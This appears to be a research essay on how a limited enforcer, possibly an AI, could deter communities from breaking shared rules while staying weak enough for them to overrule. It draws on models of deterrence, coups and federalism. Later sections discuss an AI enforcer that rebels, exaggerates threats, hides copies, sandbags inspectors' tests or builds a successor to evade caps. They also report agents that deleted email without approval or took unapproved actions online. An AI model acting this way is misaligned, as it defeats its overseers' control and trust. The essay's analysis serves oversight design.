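When punishment is scarce, keeping it in reserve can be more useful than using it, which gives the enforcer a reason not to punish anyone. Jehiel and Leduc (2026), in *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests*, studied a government that can crack down on a growing protest only once. Their reasoning also applies to the ten communities. Suppose one community has violated, and the enforcer has a single strike, which would hit a violator at random. If the enforcer uses the strike, the other nine can violate freely. If it waits, any second community that violated would face an even chance of losing 3, an expected loss of 1.5, so the others comply. The enforcer therefore does better by waiting, and the first community, which can work this out in advance, goes unpunished.

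More force can permit more violations, because the enforcer can wait longer before using its one strike. If the strike can hit B violators and each one hit loses F, each of n violators expects to lose B × F/n. Jehiel and Leduc define the dissuasion threshold m as the smallest n at which this expected loss is below the gain from violating. They prove that when everyone is patient and can see how many have already violated, at most m − 2 communities will ever do so, because beyond that point the enforcer would rather strike than lose its power to deter. If the gain is 1.1 and F is 3, the threshold for a strike that hits one violator is three, so at most one community violates. A strike that hits three violators raises the threshold to nine and the maximum to seven.

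The problem shrinks if the enforcer can act repeatedly, since it loses less by punishing the first violator. A firm commitment also helps. According to the 2024 version of *On the Power of Reaction Time in Deterring Collective Actions*, a punisher who promises to target offenders in the order they offended can discipline a whole population with a "single bullet", because nobody wants to go first. Operation Ceasefire, an American programme against gang killings, worked on this principle. According to Kapon and colleagues, it publicly prioritised homicides in the order they occurred.

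Communities able to inspect an AI enforcer's code could check that it would keep a promise to always punish violations. However, an enforcer that always punishes will also punish the wrong community if there is a mistake about who was responsible.

### How communities could defeat the threat

Communities can defeat the announced order by coordinating a revolt. The first community in the order will not violate alone, since it would gain 1 and lose 3, but the other nine can compensate it for being punished. If each gives it 0.3, it receives 2.7 and all ten end up 0.7 ahead, the same as their average result under random punishment. To make the revolt unprofitable, the enforcer must again be able to punish four communities at once, so that the total loss of 12 exceeds the total gain of 10. Smaller revolts are less of a threat, because even if the enforcer can punish only one community, two would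 together lose more than they gained and three would only break even. The first community also has to trust the others to pay it afterwards.

An enforcer can substitute speed for force only when violators act one at a time. Jehiel and Leduc (2025), in *On the Power of Reaction Time in Deterring Collective Actions*, found that in that case a quick punisher can stop a movement from forming even with a small budget. When everyone acts at once, the size of the budget is decisive. They suggest that this is why street demonstrations take a larger budget to deter than activism on social media. A limited enforcer therefore needs its reserves mainly for simultaneous attacks, and it could need much less force if it has good intelligence about secret agreements between communities.

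Secrecy can also defeat the threat. If the enforcer detects only a quarter of violations, even the first community in the queue expects to lose only 0.75, so it violates. The enforcer must then either detect more than a third of violations or raise the punishment above 4. Secrecy can also give the enforcer a reason to delay punishment. In Jehiel and Leduc's 2026 model, a government whose opponents cannot see how large their movement has become may delay its crackdown, because acting would reveal the size. Meanwhile, the movement may grow past the point where punishment deters anyone. An enforcer that promptly published every violation it found would not have this reason to delay.

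If a violation is worth 4 rather than 1, a punishment of 3 won't deter it, even if the punishment is certain. Conquering a rich neighbour could easily be worth more than anything a small enforcer could destroy. The enforcer might instead reduce the gain, for example by helping the neighbour defend itself so that an invasion would probably fail. This could take much less strength than defeating the invader without the neighbour's help. Making an invader give back what it has already taken is harder, because that usually requires brute force.

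A powerful community may also lose less from a strike. A strike that makes a small community lose 3 might make one with spare factories and good backups lose only 0.5. Its leaders may not care about the damage, either. *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs* (Schelling, 1967) points out that a government can shift the harm of a conflict onto its population, and may care less about those people than its enemy does. Bombing such a country's power stations would leave ordinary people cold without changing the government's decision. The enforcer has to be able to take or damage something the decision-makers themselves want to keep. A community becomes harder to deter as it grows, because it can gain more by breaking the rules and would lose less from a strike.

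### Where threats do not work

Some violators fear no loss, so threats cannot deter them. Schelling notes that the threat of damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle. It would also fail against self-replicating machines that carry on whatever happens to the community that released them, or against leaders who would accept any loss for their cause. In his 1967 paper, he says deterrence is also meaningless in a purely zero-sum conflict, where whatever one side loses the other gains. He thought real conflicts almost never take this form, because war leaves both sides with losses they cannot recover. Threats should therefore work against most communities, but an enforcer might meet one that they cannot deter.

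Whether the enforcer can tolerate that exception depends on the harm. After a border raid, it can return the territory, compensate the victims and strengthen its threat for next time. It can do none of this after an act that kills everyone. Threatening punishment also adds little when the violator would die in the disaster too, because anyone willing to cause it has already accepted the worst possible loss.

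The danger grows with the number of communities. Suppose each has a one-in-a-million chance per century of doing something that would destroy all the others. The risk of disaster per century is then about 1 in 100,000 with ten communities and 63 per cent with a million. Jordan Stone's *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making the same point about 100 billion settled star systems, which together would face 100 billion centuries' worth of such risk every century. Stone is unsure whether any act could destroy a galactic civilisation, and his estimate of the probability varies from day to day between 20 and 70 per cent. He also thinks the danger would be much smaller if advanced civilisations tended to arrive at similar values, because few would then want to take the risk.

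A threat can fail to deter because the enforcer is too far away, even when the harm is reversible and the violator has plenty to lose. *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement* lists the speed of punishment as an element of deterrence, alongside its likelihood and severity. Punishment between stars is slow because news of a violation travels at the speed of light at best, and the response then has to cover the same distance back. If a community values a loss 1 per cent less for every year it lies in the future, a loss of 3 units about 110 years away matters less to it than a gain of 1 unit now. An enforcer more than about 55 light-years away therefore could not deter a violation worth 1 unit with that punishment, even if it were certain to respond.

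Between galaxies the delay is millions of years, and Forethought also questions whether anyone would respond at all. A punitive expedition would be difficult and take a lot of resources, and those in each neighbouring galaxy would prefer to stay out of the conflict and strengthen their own defences. The aggressor would also have had all that time to build on its conquest. Forethought would therefore put an enforcer in every star system. That enforcer also has to step in before anyone commits an act that could destroy everything.

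### Why prevention takes more

Prevention means making a violation impossible or stopping it before it takes effect, whatever the violator expects. It needs much better detection than deterrence does. An enforcer that catches nine attempts in ten is ample for deterrence if the punishment is three times the gain, because the violator's expected loss is then 2.7 times the gain. The same detection rate is poor for prevention, because a community that suffers nothing for a failed attempt can try again, and over ten attempts it has a 65 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

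Preventing violations also requires earlier and wider surveillance than punishing them does. An enforcer that punishes can investigate after a violation, when there are victims, wreckage and witnesses. To prevent one, it has to recognise preparations, many of which look like ordinary industry or science, so it must watch everyone capable of preparing a violation, including the great majority who never would. Forethought's nightwatchman would look out for superweapons, unauthorised spacecraft and any attempt to blind it. It would also have to ensure that every new superintelligence in its star system was either aligned with it or unable to interfere.

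Once the enforcer finds a violation, it must stop it in time, against whatever resistance the community puts up. This is brute force in Schelling's sense, so the strength the enforcer needs depends on the community's own strength. Fifty warships that could make an invasion unprofitable might be useless for storming a heavily defended laboratory before an experiment there is finished. Forethought therefore wants the enforcer to have a decisive advantage in every system.

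Forethought wants vigilance to vary by rule. It is tolerable if lax surveillance lets a few people avoid taxes, but surveillance to prevent the destruction of the universe would have to be extremely reliable. This suggests reserving prevention for a very short list of acts and relying on threats for everything else.

An enforcer could also act earlier, by threatening to punish a community for building a forbidden machine. Since the machine has not yet harmed anyone, the enforcer has time to respond and needs only the power to hurt the community. This takes less force than storming the site but almost as much surveillance, and it still fails against a community that does not mind the punishment.

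Stone considers several ways to stop dangerous acts, including limits on the communities. If triggering a disaster required the energy of many stars, the rules might bar any community from having that much. In Stone's first version, an enforcer with more resources than anyone else upholds this limit. In another version, the communities jointly contain any member that exceeds its share. Stone fears that a few of them would eventually reject the limit and pool their resources, which becomes very likely if there are billions of communities.

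A third suggestion, which Stone takes from Jacob Watts, comes closest to a limited enforcer. A monitoring system built into every community's infrastructure would watch for particular dangers and delete all irrelevant data. It would have little power of its own and would only alert others. This might work on Earth or within one solar system, where strong communities are close enough to act on a warning. It would not help a remote star system whose nearest neighbours are years away.

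### Which rules a limited enforcer can uphold

A limited enforcer can uphold a rule when outsiders can usually detect violations, the damage can be repaired, punishment comes reasonably soon, and the violator's leaders have more to lose than to gain. Some of the rules that communities are likely to share meet these conditions much better than others.

| Shared rule | Can outsiders detect a violation? | Is the damage reversible? | What a limited enforcer can do |
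|---|---|---|---|
| No seizing of others' resources | Usually | Mostly | Deter it, and demand compensation |
| No conquest | Almost always | Partly | Deter it while the prize is smaller than the loss it can inflict |
| Free exit | Only with access to the people inside | Partly | Deter closed borders, but not subtle pressure to stay |
| No weapons of mass killing | Often only through inspections | No, once somebody uses them | Deter most production, without any guarantee |
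| No extreme cruelty within a community | Only through intrusive monitoring | No | Deter some of it, if it can look inside |
| No acts that could destroy everyone | Only by monitoring preparations | No | Very little without local prevention |

Of the most important rules, the ban on conquest is the one best suited to a limited enforcer, because invasions are hard to hide and the victim's own defences help to resist them. The enforcer can therefore protect a small community from a much larger neighbour without being stronger than that neighbour, provided that its forces would survive a first strike and could destroy something the neighbour's leaders value more than the conquest.

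Protecting people's freedom to leave a community depends more on the enforcer's access to them than on its force. If people can contact the enforcer privately, or inspectors can interview them, a modest punishment may be enough to keep the borders open. Without that access, even a very strong enforcer would not know whom to punish.

Weapons of mass destruction are a borderline case, because a limited enforcer could deter most communities from building them but could not guarantee that none would try. Whether this is acceptable depends on how many people one failure could kill. If a single community could destroy all the others, the communities need something strong enough to forcibly stop an attempt anywhere.

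## Can an enforcer be strong enough to deter and weak enough to be checked?

A force created to protect people could also harm them. James Madison (1788) wrote in *The Federalist 51* that the founders of a government must first enable it to control the governed, and then oblige it to control itself. The strength that helps with the first task makes the second harder. Political scientists call this conflict the guardianship dilemma.

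Madison relied mainly on dividing the government so that its parts would check each other, but he also compared federal and state military strength. In *The Federalist 46* (1788), he imagined the federal government raising the largest army the country could support and turning it against the states. He estimated that a standing army could include at most one person in a hundred, or 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers. The states could oppose it with a militia of nearly half a million, outnumbering it by more than fifteen to one.

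Madison's calculation addresses how strong the army could safely be, but not whether it could restrain a single disobedient state. Half a million militiamen spread evenly over thirteen states would be about 38,000 per state, more than the largest possible federal army. Regular soldiers fight better than militia, but an army that posed no danger to the states together might still have been too weak to control one of them.

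### The workable range

An enforcer between communities must be strong enough to deter any single community and weak enough for many of them together to overrule it. The levels of strength that meet both conditions form its workable range. The example below uses invented numbers and does not come from a published model.

Suppose the enforcer must be at least twice as strong as the strongest community to deter it, and at most half as strong as all the communities together so that they can overrule it. Both conditions can hold only if the strongest community has no more than 25 per cent of the communities' combined strength.

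With 20 communities of strength 1, the enforcer's strength can be anywhere from 2 to 10. If one community grows while the others stay the same, each unit of growth raises the lower limit by 2 but the upper limit by only 0.5. When that community reaches strength 4, the range is 8 to 11.5, and the two limits meet when it reaches about 6.3. When it reaches strength 8, the enforcer needs at least 16 but may have at most 13.5, so no level works unless loyal communities lend the enforcer some of their own strength.

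The result depends heavily on the assumed multipliers of two. If the enforcer needs d times the strength of the strongest community, and the communities together need k times the enforcer's strength, the strongest community can hold at most 1/(d × k) of the total. With both multipliers at 3, the limit is a ninth. But an enforcer that only has to hurt a community, in Schelling's sense, may need less strength than the community has. If d is a half and k is 2, some enforcer strengths meet both requirements however large the strongest community becomes. If stopping a dangerous project by force takes five times the community's strength, by contrast, and k is still 2, the limit falls to a tenth.

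The 25 per cent limit also assumes that the strongest community would help to overrule the enforcer. If that community stayed out of the fight, its share of the total would have to be no more than a fifth for the others to succeed. If it sided with the enforcer, its share would have to be no more than a seventh.

### The communities that overrule the enforcer

A coalition strong enough to correct a faulty enforcer is also strong enough to defeat a good one and then break the shared rules. The enforcer's strength determines how large such a coalition must be. For 20 communities of strength 1, the same multipliers give these results:

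| Enforcer's strength | Communities it can deter at once | Communities it takes to overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 7 | 3 | 14 |
| 10 | 5 | 20 |

Choosing the enforcer's strength is therefore much like choosing the majority required to amend a constitution. At strength 2, any four aggressive communities could remove the enforcer and attack the other sixteen. At strength 10, a single community could save a faulty enforcer by refusing to join the others against it. A strength of 7 gives something like a two-thirds rule, but the enforcer could not reliably deter a group of between four and thirteen communities, and the group could not be confident of beating it.

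Madison also worried about unjust majorities, and he considered two ways to protect minorities from them. One was an authority independent of the majority. He thought this safeguard precarious because the authority might side with the majority or turn against everyone. An enforcer that nobody can overrule is an authority of this kind. He preferred the other way, which was to include so many different interests that an unjust majority would rarely form. By this reasoning, a limited enforcer is safer with many varied communities than with a few similar ones.

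The same variety might also stop communities from uniting against a bad enforcer. Madison thought federal overreach would alarm every state at once and quickly unite them. That is plausible if the enforcer threatens every community, but a cunning one could target unpopular communities one at a time and reassure the rest.

Even communities that agree the enforcer has gone wrong may not act against it. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) treats the overthrow of a government as a coordination problem, where success depends on how many people take part relative to the government's strength. Each participant gains b if the attempt succeeds and loses k if it fails, so joining is worthwhile when P × b is greater than (1 − P) × k, where P is the chance of success. A community that would lose three times as much from failure as it would gain from success therefore joins only if it thinks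 the chance of success is above 75 per cent. Since that chance depends on what the others do, 20 communities that are strong enough together to succeed might all hold back because each expects the others to.

A small enforcer can deter many violators by announcing the order in which it would punish them. This works just as well against communities with a good reason to resist, so an enforcer may be hard to overrule even when its strength is well below the upper limit. Madison argued that the American states could plan resistance together because they already had governments and officers. Communities would have the same advantage over scattered individuals, provided the enforcer does not control how they communicate.

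### When a guardian would rebel

The workable range concerns what an enforcer could do if it turned against the communities. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) examines when a guardian would choose to turn. In its model, a ruler needs a general to defend her against an outside threat, such as a foreign army or a rebellion.

Every fight in the model follows a formula called a contest function. A fighter with competence θ and resources m, facing an opponent with resources r, wins with probability θm/(θm + r). If x is the general's competence multiplied by his resources, his chance of winning is x/(x + r). A fighter with twice the opponent's strength therefore wins two fights in three, but winning nine in ten takes nine times the strength. If the communities together wanted a 90 per cent chance of overruling the enforcer, and the enforcer still needed twice the strength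 of the strongest community, that community could hold at most an eighteenth of the communities' total strength. Twenty equal communities would only just meet this condition, and the enforcer would have to be between 2 and about 2.2 times as strong as one of them.

The ruler moves first, choosing how competent the general should be, how many resources he gets and which social group he comes from. His group determines b, how much he values life under the present regime, on a scale from 0 (death or prison) to 1 (ruling the country himself). The general then either stays loyal or attempts a coup. A coup reduces his payoff by c whether or not it works, and it succeeds with probability x/(x + 1), because McMahon and Slantchev set the strength of the ruler's own defences at 1.

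Finally, the outside threat arrives, with strength T. If the general is loyal or has taken power, he fights it and wins with probability x/(x + T). If his coup failed, the ruler fights it with the same resources and her own competence, also set at 1. Anyone the threat defeats is left with 0.

Loyalty is therefore worth b × x/(x + T) to the general. A coup is worth x/(x + 1) × x/(x + T) − c, because he has to defeat both the ruler and the threat before he can enjoy power. Comparing the two shows that he stays loyal when

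T ≥ (x/c) × [x/(x + 1) − (b + c)].

If the chance of a successful coup, x/(x + 1), is no greater than b + c, the right-hand side is zero or negative and the general is loyal whatever the threat. A stronger general is loyal only if the threat is large enough. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the results are:

| General's strength (x) | Chance that a coup succeeds | Stays loyal if the threat is | Chance of beating a threat of 9 |
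|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 70% | Any size | 21% |
| 4 | 80% | At least 2 | 31% |
| 9 | 90% | At least 9 | 50% |

A threat encourages loyalty because it makes power less valuable, while the losses from a coup stay the same. For a general of strength 9 facing a threat of 1, loyalty is worth 0.45 and a coup 0.61. At a threat of 9, both are worth 0.25. At a threat of 20, loyalty is worth about 0.16 and a coup 0.08. The ruler can therefore safely give her general more resources when she faces a more dangerous enemy. This contradicts the usual belief that serious threats make coups more likely by forcing rulers to build strong armies.

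McMahon and Slantchev prove that no coup occurs when everyone knows the size of the threat. The ruler picks the most competent general she can find from a group that benefits from her regime. If he would remain loyal with all the resources needed to meet the threat, she gives him that much. Otherwise, she gives him only as much as he can have and still remain loyal. The dilemma is then manageable, but a general with restricted resources may lose to the enemy.

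The dilemma returns when only the general knows how large the threat is. Suppose the ruler knows only that its strength is either 2 or 9. A general of strength 4 will be loyal in both cases, but has only a 31 per cent chance of beating the large threat. A general of strength 9 has a 50 per cent chance of beating it, but if the threat is small, he will rebel and probably win. If these were the only two options and resources cost nothing, the ruler should choose the stronger general only if she put the chance of a small threat below roughly a quarter. In the full model, a ruler who accepts the risk of a coup usually still gives the general fewer resources than the large threat requires, so she may also be poorly defended.

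The evidence for the model is suggestive. McMahon and Slantchev point to research finding fewer coups during wars and crises, when the threat is large and obvious. But wars may also prevent coups by giving officers fewer opportunities or by rallying the public behind the ruler. Another study found that larger military budgets did not make coups more likely to succeed, which seems to contradict the contest function. McMahon and Slantchev reply that the budgets included salaries and pensions, which do not help anyone win a fight.

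### Resources or competence?

In the model, a general's strength in a fight depends only on his competence multiplied by his resources, so a ruler could limit either. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that she should always limit resources, because a competent general costs her no more than an incompetent one, who wastes the resources he gets. To support this, they traced the careers of 27 senior Iraqi commanders after the war with Iran ended in 1988. Saddam Hussein kept 11 in the same position and promoted another eight, although the war had shown how capable they were and the danger from Iran had receded. The same reasoning favours limiting an AI's resources rather than its capabilities.

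Other models support some limit on competence. *A Relational Theory of Autocracy*, by Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja, studies rulers whose only danger comes from their own agents, who may later become rulers and face the same problem. Such rulers generally want agents who are neither too incompetent nor too competent, as Gehlbach explains in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*. More competent rulers can tolerate more competent agents, which suggests that communities with good AI systems of their own could safely accept a more capable enforcer.

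In an earlier model by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, a competent adviser is better at noticing when the enemy is weak, and so has more opportunity to betray the ruler. McMahon and Slantchev object that competence should also help to defeat the enemy. Both are probably true of an AI enforcer. Greater capability would help it win fights, but would also let it learn things its overseers don't know, which brings the dilemma back. The case for capping only resources is therefore weaker for an AI than for a general.

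### What carries over to an AI enforcer

The guardian's superior knowledge is the feature of McMahon and Slantchev's model that applies most clearly to an AI enforcer. Rost cites the political theorist Robert Dahl's objection to rule by guardians, that no group has ever shown the knowledge and virtue the job requires. An AI might have the knowledge, but in the model a guardian's knowledge is dangerous when its overseers do not share it.

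An enforcer could exploit this advantage by exaggerating threats. McMahon and Slantchev's *Appendix C* points out that a military has a reason to misreport a threat if the truth would lead the ruler to restrict the military. Rulers know this, so they may distrust even accurate reports. Similarly, if an AI warned of a secret fleet, communities might not know whether it was telling the truth or protecting its budget. They could ask their own AI systems to check, much as rulers set up competing intelligence services. Communities would probably know more about one another's forces than a ruler knows about a distant enemy, but hidden weapons programmes would still be hard to assess.

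An AI enforcer may not want power the way the generals in McMahon and Slantchev's model do. They assume that b + c is less than 1, so that every general would take power if success were certain. An AI that cared only about upholding the shared rules might value its present position as much as total control. If so, b would be 1, and the AI would stay loyal at any strength.

But the communities would have to choose the enforcer's strength, x, without knowing b. If they feared that b might be as low as 0.1, with c still at 0.2, they could count on the enforcer's loyalty at every level of threat only if x were no more than 0.43. An enforcer of that strength would beat a threat of 9 less than 5 per cent of the time. How much strength the communities can safely allow therefore depends heavily on their evidence about what the AI wants.

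Fear of loss may not carry over to an AI either. An AI with hidden copies might lose little from a failed revolt, and might have no equivalent of the personal cost c. The result that serious threats keep guardians loyal depends on that cost. If c is zero, a larger threat reduces the value of loyalty and of power in the same proportion, so the size of the threat no longer affects whether the enforcer stays loyal. With b at 0.5, the enforcer would then be loyal only up to x = 1.

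McMahon and Slantchev's game ends after a single threat, but an enforcer would still exist afterwards. A general of strength 9 who stayed loyal against a threat of 9 would have a strong reason to rebel once the threat had gone. *Appendix C* adds that rulers may respond by keeping an enemy alive or even provoking one. Communities would do better to reduce the enforcer's resources after each emergency, but they would have to do so before it used the calm to rebel. An AI that does not age could wait a long time for a suitable moment.

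The model also makes the problem look harder than it would be among many similar communities. McMahon and Slantchev focus mostly on threats at least as strong as the ruler's own defences. If one of 20 equal communities became an aggressor, the other 19 together would be 19 times as strong. An enforcer with half the combined strength of those 19 would beat the aggressor about 90 per cent of the time under the contest function, and the 19 would still be twice as strong as the enforcer. The dilemma becomes severe only when one community approaches the combined strength of all the others.

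### A guardian that stands aside

A guardian can also betray people by doing nothing. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that dictators who choose competent armies have more to fear from inaction than from coups. A professional army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has little reason to risk itself for the old ruler. It becomes reliably loyal only when radical opponents threaten the whole elite, including the army.

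Suppose an enforcer values its present role at 0.5 and the role a conqueror would give it at 0.3, and would get nothing if it fought and lost. Fighting is then worthwhile only if its chance of winning is above 60 per cent. A stronger conqueror makes the enforcer more likely to stand aside, whereas in McMahon and Slantchev's model a stronger threat made it more loyal. Paine's *Supporting Information* for the article shows which form of disloyalty an army would prefer. An army that would fare badly under the new regime prefers a coup, and one that would fare well prefers to stand aside. In between, it prefers a coup when the outsiders are weak and standing aside when they are strong.

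Keeping the enforcer weak does not prevent it from deliberately letting a conqueror through, and probably makes that more likely. A weak enforcer is less likely to win a fight, so it has more reason to avoid one. It also has a better excuse, because nobody could easily tell whether it had really tried to stop the conqueror. The communities' ability to overrule it would be of little use once the conquest was complete.

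The remedy is to ensure that the enforcer would gain nothing under a conqueror. *Crafting the Dictator's Military*, an earlier paper by Paine, found that armies personally tied to a ruler fight harder than professional armies against moderate opponents, because they would fare worse under the new regime. The builders of an AI might make it unusable without authorisation from many communities, so that a conqueror could not keep it in service. This would motivate the AI to resist only if it cared about staying in service. An AI that wanted only to uphold the rules would not need this incentive, but it might still not resist if it thought it had no hope of succeeding.

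### The same dilemma in federations

A federation resembles a group of communities more closely than a ruler and an army do, because its central government has to control several governments that also have to control it. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast, 1997) describes two dilemmas: how to stop the centre from overwhelming its members, and how to stop the members from free-riding on one another. *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* (de Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast, 2007) explains that easing one dilemma makes the other worse. Bednar had already analysed the second dilemma as an "N + 1 game" between N states and one central government.

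De Figueiredo and Weingast first ask when states need a centre at all. Each state can contribute 1 to a common project, which multiplies the contributions by B and shares the result equally among all the states, including those that paid nothing. The states cooperate until one fails to pay, and then stop for good. Let δ be the value they place on a payoff next year compared with the same payoff now. If B × δ is less than 1, the largest group that can cooperate is B(1 − δ)/(1 − Bδ). With B at 1.5, that is six states if δ is 0.6, and there is no limit if δ is above two-thirds. A few patient communities might therefore share costs without an enforcer if they could see who had paid. Conquest is different because a conquered community cannot retaliate later by withdrawing its cooperation.

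When the states do need a centre, it fines those it catches not paying. By Becker's condition, the expected fine has to exceed the contribution. If the centre kept everything it collected, the states would leave and it would receive nothing afterwards. It will not do this if the states let it keep at least 1 − δ of each contribution. The states will stay only if what they get back is worth more to them than what they contributed. With B at 1.5 and δ at 0.9, an arrangement can last if the centre returns between 67 and 90 per cent of the money. A written constitution helps the states secure the full 90 per cent, because they can agree in advance that they will all leave if the centre returns less. Communities could use a written definition of overreach in the same way, so that each would know when to expect the others to act.

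In the most useful version of the model, the states decide how powerful the centre should be. More power helps the centre produce common benefits but also makes it harder for states to leave, for instance because the centre can use force against a state that secedes. The centre can then keep more for itself, and it takes most from the states that would find it hardest to leave. The states stop adding power when the extra benefits no longer outweigh their weaker bargaining position. A centre that designs the federation chooses at least as much power as the states would, and often more. It goes as far as it can without driving out the state that would find it hardest to leave. The published version of *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (2005) retains this trade-off between common benefits, punishment and the difficulty of leaving. The trade-off is a good reason for communities building an enforcer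 not to let it set its own strength.

The model also points to cutting off an enforcer's supplies as a way to check it without fighting it. This works only while the enforcer depends on the communities, so one that earned its own resources, as Neyman's might, would escape the check. Suppose that 20 communities each provide 5 per cent of an enforcer's energy, that it cannot store or replace this energy, and that it needs 60 per cent to operate. It could keep operating if eight communities refused to supply it, but not if nine did. The communities could therefore disable a faulty enforcer even if it would win a war against them, but nine aggressors could also disable a working one just before an attack.

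## What can be capped, and would the enforcer keep to it?

Communities that supply an enforcer's energy can ration it, and they could limit many other things too. Some limits are much easier to check than others. Nearly all have a loophole, because an enforcer that is forbidden to grow stronger itself can often get the same advantage from somebody or something else.

### Capping what the enforcer is able to do

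The strictest capability cap, and the easiest to check, is to freeze the enforcer in the form the communities approved. An AI model is a large file of numbers. Inspectors can compute a short digital fingerprint of the file, which changes if any number changes, and compare it with the fingerprint of the approved version. But the same model can do more with better software tools, a longer memory or more time to think, and a thousand copies can do things that one cannot. A freeze has to cover all of this too, which takes far more inspection than checking a file.

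A looser cap lets outsiders upgrade the enforcer but forbids it to modify itself. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes three kinds of self-modification that such a ban might cover. Some programs change only how their code looks, as computer viruses do to escape detection. Others tune themselves within their existing design, and their gains usually shrink fast. A program that speeds up other programs might make itself 20 per cent faster on the first attempt and 3 per cent faster on the second, and soon stop improving. A recursively self-improving system also gets better at improving itself, and may replace its whole design several times. An enforcer probably needs some tuning, for instance to recognise new kinds of ship, so a sensible ban would let it tune itself but not redesign itself.

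Telling the two apart requires a measure of capability. Yampolskiy notes that a general-purpose system may get better in one field and worse in another, which makes it hard to say whether it has improved. Inspectors would therefore need separate limits for abilities such as hacking, weapons design and persuasion. They would also have to consider that an enforcer might deliberately do badly on their tests.

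The cap on Goertzel's AI Nanny limits how fast it can improve but not how intelligent it can eventually become. If intelligence could be measured on a numerical scale, a system that improved by 1 per cent a year would be about seven times as intelligent by the end of the Nanny's 200-year mandate, and one that improved by 5 per cent a year would be about 17,000 times as intelligent.

The main loophole in a ban on self-modification is that the enforcer could build a successor. Yampolskiy observes that a system replacing all of its own code is creating a different system with the same goals. An enforcer could create such a system without changing its own code, by writing a stronger AI from scratch or by advising a friendly community's engineers on how to build one. The ban must therefore cover any help with making a more capable AI.

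Builders could also train the enforcer only for its task. Some AI systems predict the shapes of proteins extremely well and have no other skills, so nobody worries that they will take over a government. But an enforcer has to recognise disguised weapons factories, predict how leaders will react to a threat and notice when they are lying. A system that can do all that can probably also deceive people. Narrow training is more promising if the job is split between systems, with one that only reads satellite images and another that only steers interceptors. Inspectors can check that each system is narrow by testing it on tasks it should be unable to do.

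In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls limiting a system's intellectual abilities or its access to information "stunting". One example is running the system on slow hardware. Inspectors can measure processor speed and memory, and record what data the system receives. Bostrom warns that too much stunting makes an AI useless, while too little leaves it clever enough to undo the restriction. An AI given little information might also infer a great deal from it. An enforcer needs to know a lot about the communities, so its builders could withhold information only on other subjects, such as how its inspectors work.

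### Capping what the enforcer holds

Resources are easier to measure than abilities. Inspectors can count computer chips, meter electricity and look for the waste heat of hidden machines. A limit on energy also covers robots and factories, which a limit on chips would miss. But better software would let the enforcer do more with the same chips. If it doubled the useful work of each chip every year, the same chips would do about a thousand times as much after ten years. A cap on computing power therefore works best alongside a freeze on software.

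Weapons with no other use are easy to count, but many machines built for other purposes can also be used as weapons. A cargo drone can ram a power station, and a factory that makes mining robots may be able to switch to interceptors within weeks. A cap on force should therefore include whatever the enforcer could build before the communities had time to respond.

An enforcer can also get around a cap on what it owns by borrowing. It might rent computers from one community and take command of another's fleet. Communities may want to allow this in an emergency, when loyal members need to reinforce an enforcer that is too weak alone. Counting everything the enforcer controls, whoever owns it, would at least make the borrowing visible, and loans could expire automatically. The count would still miss help that the enforcer doesn't control, such as mercenaries.

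Limiting the enforcer's budget makes renting and hiring harder, but it doesn't make the enforcer spend its money on keeping the peace. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan dealt with the same problem in *The Power to Tax* (1980). They assumed that a government raises as much revenue as it can and keeps whatever it doesn't have to spend, a worst case that a constitution should guard against. They proposed a tax that raises money only if the government does its job. For example, a government that must pay for roads from a tax on driving has to build roads to collect the tax.

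An enforcer funded by a levy on trade between communities would similarly have a reason to keep the peace, since war stops trade. Suppose that spending s on peacekeeping produces a levy of 20 × √s. An enforcer that wanted to keep as much money as possible would spend 100, collect 200 and keep the remaining 100. If it instead received a fixed income of 200, it would spend nothing on peacekeeping and keep everything.

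However, the levy rewards the enforcer for protecting trade, while the shared rules are about other things. It would have a strong incentive to guard busy shipping lanes, but little incentive to protect a poor community that trades with nobody or to help people leave a closed community. An enforcer trying to raise more revenue might press isolated communities to open their markets. Communities could tie part of its income to other measures, such as how many people cross borders freely, but it could then try to influence those figures too.

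### Limiting what the enforcer may do

A scope limit is usually a list of powers, and a determined reader can interpret those powers very broadly. The United States Constitution allows Congress to regulate commerce among the states. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court decided that this power covered wheat a farmer had grown to feed his own animals, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national market. An enforcer with the power to prevent conquest could similarly argue that it may edit nationalist schoolbooks because they lead to wars. An outside court may not stop it, since the Supreme Court itself approved the broad reading in the wheat case. Listing the actions the enforcer may take, as well as the purposes it may pursue, leaves less room for such readings.

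Computer security offers a stricter approach, the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the permissions their job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). An enforcer investigating a shipyard would get access to that yard's records for a month, and to nothing else. Inspectors can check which of its permissions it has used and withdraw the others.

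Withholding a permission restricts an AI even when it forgets or misreads its instructions. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an AI agent to her email and told it to suggest messages to delete and wait for her approval. The agent apparently lost this instruction while condensing a very large inbox, and it started deleting messages. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. With read-only access, the agent could not have deleted anything, even after losing the instruction.

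The same gap between orders and permissions appeared in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unapproved actions on the live internet. One tried to contribute malicious code to a public software project. The test environment gave the agents more access than their task called for, so they did not have to break out of it to do this.

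Permissions can also become too broad as a job changes. Soto (2026) points out in *When One Task Becomes Another* that an agent may keep a legitimate goal while finding workarounds that exceed its authority. She would have an outside system decide whether to allow the next action whenever the task changes in an important way. An enforcer with permission to inspect a shipyard would then need new permission to disable it. Waiting for that permission takes time, so this safeguard suits slow violations better than surprise attacks.

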